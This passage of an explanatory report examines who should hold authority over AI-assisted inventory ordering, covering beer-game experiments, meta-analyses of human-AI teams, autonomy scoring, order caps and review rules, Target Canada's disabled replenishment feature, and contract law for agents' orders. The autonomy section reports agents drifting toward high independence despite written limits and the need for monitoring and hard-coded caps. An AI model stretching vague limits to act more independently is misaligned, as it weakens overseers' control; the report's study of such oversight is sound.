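| The model, with the formula's advice | 0.538 | 0.385 |
| The formula, using the model's forecasts | 0.501 | 0.218 |

When deliveries were reliable, it worked best to have the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order. The model could use the date and the product description to predict that swimwear sales would fall in November, which the formula could not do. Microsoft's planning assistant divides its work similarly, with a language model changing the inputs and a solver doing the calculation.

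The model was worse at arithmetic and at ignoring noise. In one problem, demand averaged about 100 units and happened to reach 145 one week. The model treated this as a permanent increase and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Demand over the next five weeks was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63 units.

The model working alone also hardly adjusted its orders to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of weeks when a lost sale cost the same as a leftover unit, and in 76% when a lost sale cost 19 times as much, which calls for far more stock. Delivery delays keep any method from adjusting perfectly, but the formula still went from 47% to 60%. A company that lets a model place orders should therefore not assume that telling it the cost of a lost sale will have much effect.

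### Did people and the model do better together?

Baek and colleagues measure complementarity as

team's score − the higher of the person's score and the AI's score.

The team here is mode B, and the AI is the model with the formula's advice. The person alone is mode A, although those participants had the formula to help them. Nobody played without advice, so the experiment cannot show how an unaided person would compare with the software.

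Teams scored 0.5338 on average. The better of the other two averaged 0.4842, apparently because the researchers chose the better one for each product before averaging. The teams' average was 0.0496 higher, a gain of about 10%.

An average gain like this can arise even if nobody working with the AI scores higher than both the AI alone and themselves alone. Suppose Ann scores 0.40 on her own, Ben scores 0.60 and the AI scores 0.50. Ann and Ben then average 0.50, the same as the AI. When both receive the AI's advice, Ann copies it and scores 0.50, while Ben ignores it and still scores 0.60. Their average rises to 0.55, so the group shows complementarity of 0.05.

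A company would still want the extra 0.05, but it could get the same result by having the AI place Ann's orders and letting Ben place his own, without asking either of them to read advice.

Ruling this out would require comparing each participant's team score with the better of the AI's score and that participant's score without the AI. No participant played the same product both with and without the AI, but the researchers could estimate the average individual gain by comparing groups. They could also calculate the smallest share of participants who must have gained.

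For example, suppose 90% of people would score 0.50 or less on a product using the better of their own judgment and the AI. Among people who work with the AI, only 40% score 0.50 or less, so 60% score more. At most 10 percentage points of that 60% can be people who would have passed 0.50 anyway. The remaining 50% must have gained from the collaboration. The researchers repeat this calculation at every possible score and keep the largest result:

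share who gain ≥ largest value of (share at or below the score without collaboration − share at or below it with collaboration).

| Product | Average individual gain | 95% interval | Smallest share who gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% |
| Blazer | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% |
| Trousers | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% |

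The average individual gain across the three products is about 0.019, compared with the group gain of 0.050. More than half of the group gain could therefore have arisen as it did with Ann and Ben, with weaker players following the model and stronger ones ignoring it. Only the swimwear result is clearly above zero. The model was hard to beat on the blazer, where 70% of mode A participants scored no higher than it did. If 30% of people still gained there, others must have done worse than they would have by following the model or ignoring it.

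Baek and colleagues treat the smallest shares as evidence of real individual gains on all three products, since none of the intervals includes zero. But the calculation uses the largest gap in the data and can never give a negative result, so intervals that exclude zero are less reassuring than they seem. With about 20 people per product and mode, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 points. The 60.5% for swimwear is too large to be explained by chance, but the other two shares are weaker evidence.

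### Orders that never arrived

People seem to have helped most visibly with the trousers, where the formula had a serious flaw. It counted lost orders as stock in transit for the rest of the game. If the target is 250 units and an order for 100 is lost, the shop has only 150 units on hand or on the way when the formula's total reaches 250. After another loss of the same size, it has 50.

The model's instructions warned that orders might never arrive and that the formula could not detect this. Sometimes the model acted on the warning. In one benchmark problem, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in stock or on the way, but the model calculated that only 390 of them were real and ordered 210 more. At other times, the model missed the problem and followed the formula. In the later weeks of the trousers game, mode B participants ordered well above the model's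 recommendations, and some mode C participants told the model to ignore the figure for stock in transit.

Participants also departed from the model's advice after sudden jumps in demand. They ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended in summer and more than it recommended as autumn approached.

None of this depended on private information, because the model had the same sales data and product descriptions. Baek and colleagues suggest that people and language models reason about these problems in similar ways but make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. This would be a reason to let people override software even when they have no extra information. But the researchers did not calculate how much each kind of change added to the score, so the explanation is tentative.

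A company also would not need a person to catch these lost orders. Trousers arrived after one week or not at all, so a rule that wrote off any order more than a week late would have corrected the count. Real suppliers sometimes deliver late and sometimes not at all, which makes such a rule harder to write.

### Better formulas

Two later studies suggest that the formula in the experiment was a weak baseline. In *SabreAgent* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com describe ordering software that scored 0.631 on the full benchmark, against 0.538 for the best earlier method. The software does not use a language model while placing orders. The team had a language model draft seasonal sales patterns and propose ordering rules beforehand, but this raised the score by only about 0.014. The rest of the improvement came from better forecasting and inventory calculations. The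 software also checks the benchmark's stock records to see whether an order has been lost.

*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) reports a score of 0.625, also without a model. Vatsa and Eiers then tested Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than the models in the original test, on 60 randomly chosen problems. Claude saw the original formula's recommendation before each order and scored 0.560, while their own software scored 0.598 on the same problems.

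Both teams knew something about the benchmark when they developed their methods, which may have inflated their results. Neither tested its methods with people involved. The classroom scores can't make up for this, because they come from three products that may be easier or harder than the benchmark as a whole. But people would probably add less to software that already detects lost orders. Some of the benefit of human authority in the classroom may have come from correcting a poor formula, as it may have at the four British companies.

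### Most other experiments found losses

The gain from teamwork was unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People did better with an AI's help than without it, but on average the team did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The researchers express the gaps in standard deviations to combine different kinds of score. Teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below the better of person and AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second gap would be 2.3 points.

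When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the teams, so in effect, when the AI was better, giving it final authority worked better than letting people override it freely.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks.

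| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The results suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, unlike people who are bad at it. People who could barely spot fake reviews had little basis for overruling an AI that usually spotted them.

This evidence would have predicted that the classroom teams would do slightly worse than the model. Ordering stock is a decision task, the kind in which teams usually did worse, and the model scored slightly higher than the people in mode A (0.482 against 0.466). Because those scores were close, participants may have been good enough to recognise the model's worst mistakes. Baek and colleagues point instead to features of inventory work, such as repeated decisions and delayed feedback. The experiment's three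 products are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new meta-analysis limited to generative AI, which shares almost no studies with the earlier one. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

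In the new analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer result is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. It also doesn't cover who may overrule whom, which a company can leave unclear even when it divides the work clearly.

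## Writing the limits on AI authority and the rules for handover

In a 2026 survey of 1,000 senior executives by the consulting firm Capgemini, 84% said people must keep the authority to validate AI decisions, according to the trade publication MHL News. Only 25% expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025. Over the same year, the share of companies that had tried or adopted AI agents rose from 16% to 22%.

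Capgemini Research Institute (2025) also questioned 1,000 executives for the earlier survey, so a fall of 12 points is too large to be chance unless the two groups came from different kinds of company. But answers about the future depend heavily on the question. *The Messy Reality of Supply Chain Automation* (McDaniel, 2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which eight in ten executives expected "autonomous business" to become dominant by 2030. In PwC's *Turning AI ambition into end-to-end reinvention* (2026), 37% of 767 American operations leaders were comfortable letting agents run whole processes. These opinions do not show which arrangement works better.

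Giving people the authority to validate decisions means little until a company specifies which ones they will check. Alibaba's ordering software makes at least 140,000 decisions a day. A company has to put in writing what the software may do alone, what it must pass to a person, and what happens if that person doesn't answer.

### Scoring an agent's autonomy

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how independently an AI agent works. It distinguishes authority (what an agent may decide) from autonomy (how much it decides without help in practice).

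Their framework sorts an agent's dealings with people and other systems into three types. In delegation, someone gives the agent a task to complete by itself. In consultation, the agent asks for information or approval before it continues. In collaboration, both sides work on the same task. Collaboration does not count towards the score, which uses two rates:

initiative rate = tasks the agent created itself / all tasks

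consultation rate = tasks on which it consulted someone / all tasks

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The company chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. Suppose an ordering agent works on 20 tasks in a week. It creates 12 of them itself, as steps towards goals that people have set, and consults a planner on five of the 20, so its initiative rate is 0.60 and its consultation rate is 0.25. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.675.

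The initiative rate measures how much autonomy the agent has, but not how much it should have. The company has to choose an acceptable range, and the rate is a poor guide to risk because every task counts the same. An agent that asks before ordering a box of pens but orders $50,000 of stock without asking gets the same score as one that asks about the stock but not the pens. An agent can also raise its score by splitting its work into smaller steps. If it turned its own 12 tasks into 24 and consulted someone at the same rate, its score would rise to 0.75, although it would have no more authority.

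The score is more useful for noticing change. If the consultation rate dropped from 25% to 5% after a software update while the orders stayed much the same, someone should find out why. Trumpler and colleagues recommend monitoring agents for as long as they are in use, because a language model may not behave in practice as it did in testing.

They tried the framework in a ten-week version of the beer game, with agents in all four roles and five sets of instructions. At level 1, the agent may not act on its own judgement without the user's instruction. At level 3, it takes the lead but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. At level 4, it asks only when it is stuck, needs login details or is about to do something "consequential". At level 5, the user can only watch. The researchers ran 240 games, varying one player's level at a time and keeping the other three at level 3.

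When the score was 0.1 higher, costs were about €21 lower for the distributor, whose average was €211, and €7 higher for the retailer, whose average was €157. There was no clear effect for the factory or the wholesaler. Trumpler and colleagues suggest giving agents more autonomy further from the customer, where orders are harder to predict, and keeping closer control near the customer.

That advice goes well beyond the evidence. With four players tested, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result nearly one time in five, and neither of the two found here would remain significant after the usual correction for four tests. A larger problem is that the simulated user approved every request, so consulting it could never correct a bad order. The experiment measured costs but could not show whether human oversight reduces them. Trumpler and colleagues see the framework's main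 value as monitoring and control, and do not claim that it predicts performance.

The test also shows that written instructions control a language model only loosely. The five levels should have produced a wide spread of scores, but most were near the top, with an average of 0.83. A word like "consequential" lets the agent decide what counts, so a hard limit on order size has to be in ordinary code that the agent cannot change.

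### Bounds set in advance

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study such limits mathematically. A person sets a cap, and the software's decision takes effect unless it is higher:

final decision = the smaller of the software's decision and the cap

In one example, pricing software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of fuel. The station manager refuses to go above $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80, so the price is capped at $5.00. A floor similarly raises decisions that are too low. A cap differs from an override because it leaves decisions within the limit unchanged. It also differs from exception handling because nobody looks at the case before the cap applies.

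A cap set above the best decision can't do harm, because it lowers only decisions that are too high. But a very high cap rarely takes effect, and a cap below the best decision lowers good decisions too. Nobody knows the best decision beforehand, so a cap's value depends on how large its error is compared with the software's.

Suppose software estimates a product's average weekly sales from past weeks. The true average is 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and a planner has capped the estimate slightly too low, at 95. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in this invented case.

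| Sales data available | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 10 units | 8 units |
| 100 weeks | 2 units | 5 units |

With four weeks of data, even a slightly wrong cap helps because it stops the largest overestimates. With 100 weeks, the software is nearly right by itself and the cap pulls down almost every estimate. Chen and colleagues show more generally that if the software keeps improving with data and the person's limit does not, the limit usually stops helping once there is enough data. The car-parts retailer's results fit this pattern, since its buyers did better than the software on new products and worse on mature ones.

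A limit can still help when the software has plenty of data but ignores something important, such as a competitor. Suppose two shops sell the same product and have always changed their prices together. Each shop's daily sales are

90 − 10 × its own price + 5 × the other shop's price.

One shop's software has data only on the shop's own prices. Because the rival always matched those prices, each extra dollar appears to reduce sales by five units, when it would reduce them by ten if the rival did not follow. The software therefore recommends charging $9 and predicts sales of 45 units, for $405 in revenue. If the rival charges $6, the shop sells only 30 units and takes in $270. A manager who knows neither demand formula could still set a rule never to charge more than the rival. That rule would lower the price to $6, and the shop would sell 60 units and take in $360.

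Chen and colleagues find a similar benefit when the software assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand. A manager can then keep prices within the range that earned the most in the past. Finally, a rule of thumb helps when the data is faulty, because it doesn't change with each wrong entry. This case may be the most relevant to ordering, where one mistyped figure can make an order ten times too large.

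These are proofs and worked cases built on simple statistical models, and the researchers did not test them in a company. They also include little on keeping limits up to date. The fuel manager's cap of $5.00 is out of date as soon as the rival raises its price, and a limit on order size that works in March may block the stock needed for Christmas. Every limit therefore needs someone responsible for it and a review date.

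### Which orders a person should check

Instead of trimming a large order automatically, a company can pass it to a person. Reviewing everything sounds safe, but reviewers take time and sometimes spoil good orders. A simple calculation shows when a review is worth its cost:

q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × M

The values below are invented for illustration and do not come from any company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
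|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the software's order is wrong | 5% |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong order | 60% |
| L | Loss avoided by catching it | Depends on the order |
| c | Cost of the review, including any delay | $15 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer spoils a correct order | 10% |
| M | Loss from spoiling it | Depends on the order |

Of every 1,000 orders, 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 30 of these but also spoils 95 of the 950 correct orders. If a spoiled order costs as much as a wrong one (M = L), review loses money regardless of the size of the order or the cost of the reviewer.

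A spoiled order often costs less than a wrong one, because a reviewer may only trim a good order slightly. If it costs a fifth as much (M = 0.2L), the 95 spoiled orders cancel out the benefit of catching 19 wrong ones. The remaining gain equals the losses avoided on 11 wrong orders. Reviewing costs $15,000, so it pays when a wrong order would lose more than about $1,360. If a wrong order typically loses 30% of its value, the company should review orders above roughly $4,500.

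Choosing better which orders to review can matter more than lowering the threshold. Suppose the company has people review only orders based on suspicious data, such as a stock count that suddenly doubled, and 20% of these orders are wrong. The table shows how large the loss from a wrong order must be for review to save more than it costs.

| Chance that the order is wrong | A spoiled order costs as much as a wrong one | A spoiled order costs a fifth as much |
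|---|---|---|
| 5% | Review never pays | $1,360 |
| 20% | $375 | $144 |

A rule based only on value would miss many of these cheaper orders, as well as the inexpensive seal that can stop a factory.

Few companies know these numbers for their own reviewers. A company could estimate d by adding orders with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Measuring f is harder, because a changed order looks reasonable until the sales come in. The company could ignore a random sample of reviewers' changes and compare the results, as the car-parts retailer did with its buyers' overrides. The law may require human oversight of some decisions whatever the calculation shows.

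### Reviewers who lose practice

The calculation treats a reviewer's skill as fixed, but automation can erode it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who automate most of a job leave people with the parts they could not automate, which are usually the hardest. People no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice, so they need more training than before, although a company may have bought the automation partly to save on skilled staff.

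In the example above, if the reviewer's chance of catching a wrong order fell from 60% to 30%, review would no longer save money at any order size, even when spoiled orders cost only a fifth as much as wrong ones. Better software can contribute to such a drop by making errors rare. A reviewer who checks 100 orders a day sees about five errors daily when one order in 20 is wrong, but may go two weeks without seeing any when one in 1,000 is wrong. Approving everything then becomes a habit, because nearly every order is correct.

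Bainbridge studied people who controlled industrial processes, where an operator may have only minutes to react. A planner usually has longer to ask a colleague or look up old records, so lost skill may do less immediate damage. But the planner may need that skill in disruptions for which the software has little data.

One remedy is to have planners place a small, regular share of orders themselves, without seeing the software's recommendation first. Those orders will be worse on average if the software is better, but planners will stay in practice. If the company picks the orders at random, it can also keep comparing its planners with its software. Practicing on past disruptions would help planners prepare for events too rare to come up in ordinary work.

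### What a handover rule has to settle

A skilled reviewer still needs to receive the right order in time to change it. The table gives an example handover rule for the shop whose software proposes 231 units because of a promotion.

| What the rule fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The order exceeds 200 units, or the stock record differs from the last shelf count by more than 10%. |
| Recipient | The product's planner, or the planner's manager if there is no reply within two hours |
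| Time limit | 3 p.m., an hour before the supplier stops taking orders |
| Information | The proposed order, the usual order, current stock, and the promotion that explains the increase |
| Default | If nobody answers, the software orders 200 units and tells both people. |

The trigger for a handover should be something the software can measure. "Ask when unsure" is a weak rule for an agent that may be confident and wrong. The handover should go to a particular person or role, because people who share an inbox can each assume someone else will deal with the alert.

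The planner also needs to be able to do more than approve or reject a request, which were the user's only options in the beer game that Trumpler and colleagues ran. For example, a planner who has heard that the promotion will be half the planned size needs to be able to change the order or the data behind it.

Companies may easily overlook the default, since they write the rule on the assumption that someone will respond. Suppose nobody does. On the shop's earlier cost figures, with 300 units on hand or on order, the extra cost compared with the best order would be:

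| Default | The promotion goes ahead | Marketing has cancelled it |
|---|---|---|
| Order nothing | About $1,550 | About $830 |
| Order 200 units | About $29 | About $31 |

Ordering nothing is the much more expensive choice, though it might seem cautious. A default of 200 units does reasonably well in both cases. Waiting would be safer for a custom-made machine that the shop could not return. The right default depends on whether delay or a mistake costs more, and a company can work this out before the planner goes on holiday.

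The rule should also define when control returns to the software. A planner who starts ordering a product manually because of a strike may forget to hand it back when the strike ends. With an expiry date, manual control would end unless the planner renewed it and gave a reason.

### Target Canada's hidden stockouts

The American retailer Target lost track of such a switch after it expanded into Canada. It opened its first stores there in March 2013 and filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2015. *The Last Days of Target*, Castaldo's 2016 investigation for Canadian Business, draws on interviews with nearly 30 former employees. The software was conventional rather than AI, but the company still had to decide who could turn it off and when.

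In 2013 Tony Fisher, Target Canada's president, shut off the automatic replenishment system that told store staff when to refill the shelves. The system needed the exact dimensions of every product and shelf, and many were wrong, so it was making bad calculations. With it off, employees had to walk the floor and check each shelf, which was slow and led to mistakes. Target switched the system back on later that year. Fisher had good reason to take control away from software with bad data, even though the manual alternative was poor.

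The other episode came to light in 2014. A feature in the replenishment system ordered more of a product from the distribution centres when a store ran out, and some of the business analysts responsible for it were turning it off. Target judged these analysts, many of them just out of school, by the percentage of their products in stock, and a low figure could bring a call from a vice-president. With the feature off, the system did not report missing products as out of stock, so the analysts' figures looked better even though the shelves were empty.

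Anonymous former employees claimed that the analysts did this on purpose, and one told Castaldo that the analysts had learned to "game the system". Two people involved in the discovery acknowledged that human error may also have played a part, since the software was new and Target did not fully understand it. Target declined to comment on specific issues. MPR News' *The downfall of Target Canada* (2016) is an interview with Castaldo about the same investigation, so it does not independently confirm the story.

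The switch was also only a small part of Target Canada's failure. Fortune (2015) blamed poor store locations and the rush to open 124 stores, which left shelves bare. Castaldo reports that about 30% of the information in the supply chain software was accurate, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. Forecasts treated new stores as established ones, so the distribution centres overflowed while customers found empty shelves. Target's stores were already working better when it found the switched-off feature, and they improved further before the company left Canada.

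Mark Schindele, who had replaced Fisher, ordered staff to activate the feature fully, and the company saw for the first time how few of its products were really in stock. A team then built a tool that reported when anyone turned the feature on or off and checked whether there was a legitimate reason, such as a seasonal product. For some products, Target took the controls away from the analysts. This restricted override applied to the feature's on/off switch instead of to each order.

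Logging when analysts turned the software off addressed the behaviour but left the incentive in place, because Target's scores still rewarded them for doing it without good reason. Amazon's automation targets had created the opposite problem by discouraging managers from justified overrides. Target's analysts could also change the system that produced their scores. Regular shelf counts by store staff would have been harder to manipulate. There were already signs of trouble, as store employees kept phoning headquarters to ask for products that the software listed as in stock.

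Target also limited what data its system would accept. From 2014, if someone entered a product code with a missing digit, the system held the purchase order until someone corrected the code. Target's American systems already had such checks, but the Canadian operation had put them off for lack of time. A check like this stops an error before anyone has to review the resulting order.

### Do companies with better rules get better results?

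*Human-artificial intelligence collaboration in supply chain outcomes* (Vann Yaroson, Abadie and Roux, 2025) surveyed 301 managers in Britain about how much people and AI worked together, how responsibly the company used AI, and how well the supply chain was doing. "Responsible AI" meant that people could examine and question its decisions, it treated groups fairly, and its design took account of society and the environment.

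| Outcome | Direct link with human-AI collaboration | Indirect link through responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain wellbeing | 0.096, not significant | 0.306 |
| Sustainable business performance | 0.031, not significant | 0.260 |

Managers whose collaboration score was one standard deviation higher tended to give a wellbeing score about 0.4 standard deviations higher, and responsible AI accounted for roughly three quarters of that link. Collaboration went with better outcomes mostly where managers also rated their company's use of AI as responsible. This fits the idea that working with AI helps only when people can question its decisions and know who is accountable for them.

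The survey can't establish this, because every manager answered all the questions at one time. A manager who is happy with the company may rate its AI, fairness and performance highly, even if none affects the others. The researchers checked for this bias and found no sign of it, but the main test they used can miss it. The outcomes were also the managers' own ratings of broad qualities, not measurements of stock levels, costs or late deliveries.

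The sample fits the question only loosely. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform. Nearly 58% worked in services, and only 41 of the 301 were supply chain or logistics managers, though about half managed operations or production. The questions about responsible AI also covered much more than decision authority, so a company could score well on fairness and sustainability without having written down who may stop an order.

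## Who answers for an AI's decision

Suppose a clothing retailer lets an AI agent order jackets from a factory. The agent normally orders 1,000 a month at $20 each. One month the factory starts selling the jackets in packs of ten, and the agent orders 1,000 packs. The bill is $200,000 instead of $20,000, and the retailer gets ten months' supply. A planner approved the order, along with about 400 others that day. Six months later, a newspaper reports that the factory uses forced labour.

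The retailer may have to explain itself to the factory, which wants to be paid, and to an authority that enforces labour rules in supply chains. Both will deal with the company, because the agent is not a legal person. The law mostly lets the company decide which of its people should answer for what happened.

### Doing, approving and answering

The agent placed the order and the planner approved it, but that doesn't settle who is accountable. The retailer also made two mistakes, one about the size of the order and one about the factory.

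| | Size of the order | Choice of factory |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | The agent | A buyer, using software that ranked factories by price and delivery |
| Who approved it | The planner | The head of sourcing |
| Who is accountable | The manager who let the agent order without a hard limit | The head of sourcing, who left labour conditions out of the ranking |

The manager is accountable for the size of the order, even though they never saw it, because they decided what the agent could do. A limit of 2,000 jackets, written in ordinary code, would have stopped the order. The planner may share the blame for its size but had no part in choosing the factory.

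If the retailer has not written any of this down, people will probably hold the planner responsible, because the planner's name is on the approval.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, despite having had little control over the system, while the technology's reputation is protected. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

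One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

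Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them made the basic mistake of raising the nose when he should have lowered it. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. They had less than four and a half minutes before the plane hit the water. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

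American aviation rules give the pilot in command direct responsibility for the aircraft and "final authority" over it. Elish points out that this rule has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying. A planner with the final say over 400 orders that software wrote is in a similar position.

Elish does not claim that the operators and pilots did nothing wrong, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often people get blamed unfairly. She also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Its technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the public heard about it, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators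 had already traced the problem to the manufacturer.

From this contrast, Elish infers that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form right after a well-publicised accident. For the retailer, that would mean the planner is more likely to take undue blame for the factory, over which they had almost no control, than for the quantity, over which they had some. The surplus jackets would turn up quietly in a warehouse, and someone would have time to trace the problem to the pack size. A newspaper would expose the forced labour, and reporters would ask who had approved the order.

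### When it is fair to blame the planner

According to Elish, the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. A planner needs both, and enough time to use them.

A person who checks 400 orders in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to notice an order ten times the usual size, but far too little to investigate a factory.

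The planner also has to see the right number. If the screen showed "1,000", as it did every month, and left out the new pack size, the order would have looked normal and more time would not have helped. If the screen showed 10,000 jackets next to last month's 1,000, the planner would have much less of an excuse.

Authority means that the planner could have held or reduced the order without being punished. A planner with a "reject" button lacks this authority if the company scores planners on how rarely they use it, as Amazon's automation targets in effect did with its managers.

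A company can check all this before anything goes wrong. If its planners approved 100,000 orders last year and rejected none, the software may be excellent, but approval has more likely become a formality. The company can find out which by running the test with planted errors described earlier.

The opposite danger is that nobody answers for the decision at all. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that no one person seems responsible. The retailer's programmers, planners, buyers and software vendor could each blame somebody else. Naming the accountable manager before the agent places its first order guards against this and makes it harder to put all the blame on the planner.

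### Does the retailer have to pay for 10,000 jackets?

Contract law generally starts by treating the agent's order as the retailer's own. In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two companies' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. The retailer could therefore owe the money even if the planner never saw the order.

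The Act treats software as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Its drafters assumed that programs would act only within preset limits. But they foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

The Act gives more protection to people who make mistakes than to companies whose machines make them. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to correct the error can cancel the order. They must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The retailer can't use this rule because its own software made the mistake.

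Another rule in the Act could help the retailer if it had agreed with the factory on a procedure for detecting errors. If one company follows such a procedure and the other does not, the one that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Suppose the factory had agreed to query any order more than three times the usual size. If it shipped 10,000 jackets without asking, the retailer would have a good argument for cancelling. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

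### Whose mistake counts when two programs trade?

The law of mistake usually depends on what the other side knew. A clerk at the factory who had packed 1,000 jackets a month for two years might well suspect that an order for 10,000 was wrong. If software accepted the order, nobody at the factory considered whether it was wrong.

The best-known case on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that set its prices based on other traders' offers. The software's programmer, a director called Maxime Boonen, gave it a fallback price for when there were too few offers to use. That price was 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

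In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its programs, which then stopped making offers. Six days later, so few offers were left that B2C2's software switched to its fallback price. The shortage also caused Quoine's system to flag two other traders as possibly unable to repay their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received around 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

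B2C2 won on breach of contract. Four of the five appeal judges upheld that result, according to *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a note from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Quoine had argued that the court should imagine the traders meeting face to face, where nobody would have agreed to such a price. The majority rejected this as artificial because the traders had chosen to let their programs make contracts without knowing the terms in advance.

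The court asked whether Boonen, the programmer, had known or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract, so a firm that learns of a mistake after writing its software and leaves it running to profit from the mistake gets no protection. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software working and had not seriously expected anyone to pay that price.

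This reasoning works against the retailer. Whoever programmed the factory's software to accept orders presumably wanted to save time, not to exploit customers whose agents confuse packs with jackets. A factory that takes orders automatically is therefore less likely to be treated as knowing about a customer's mistake than one with an attentive clerk.

Both sides in the case used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on this when it examined the programmer's intentions. A language model may respond differently to the same order on different days, and its developers cannot foresee everything it will do. If the factory used one to handle orders, a court would learn much less from the programmer's intentions. The Court of Appeal did not decide what a court should examine instead.

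### A model law for unpredictable software

The UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) has since written rules that cover unpredictable systems. It adopted them in 2024 as the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a template for national laws and binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Under the Model Law, the first question is whose act the order was. If the two companies have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the order is the act of whoever used the system to place orders. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. By all three tests the order is the retailer's, even if another company built the agent and runs it on its own computers. The order is still the retailer's if the result was unexpected.

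This step identifies the person behind the order but does not decide who pays. For that, countries can add an optional rule, Article 8. It stops the factory from relying on the order if both of these are true:

- The retailer could not reasonably have expected its agent to place such an order.
- The factory knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it.

The retailer's case would be weak if the factory had announced the new packs a month earlier, or if the agent had made the same mistake before. It would be stronger if the change came without warning and the factory's records showed two years of orders for 1,000 jackets.

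Article 8 gives the retailer an easier test than Singapore's law of mistake does.

| Rule | What the retailer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Singapore, common law | The factory's side actually knew of a mistake about a term of the contract, such as the quantity. |
| Singapore, equity (a second set of rules, based on fairness) | The factory's side should have known of the mistake, and acted unconscionably. |
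| Model Law, Article 8 | The retailer could not reasonably have expected the order, and the factory knew or should have known this. |

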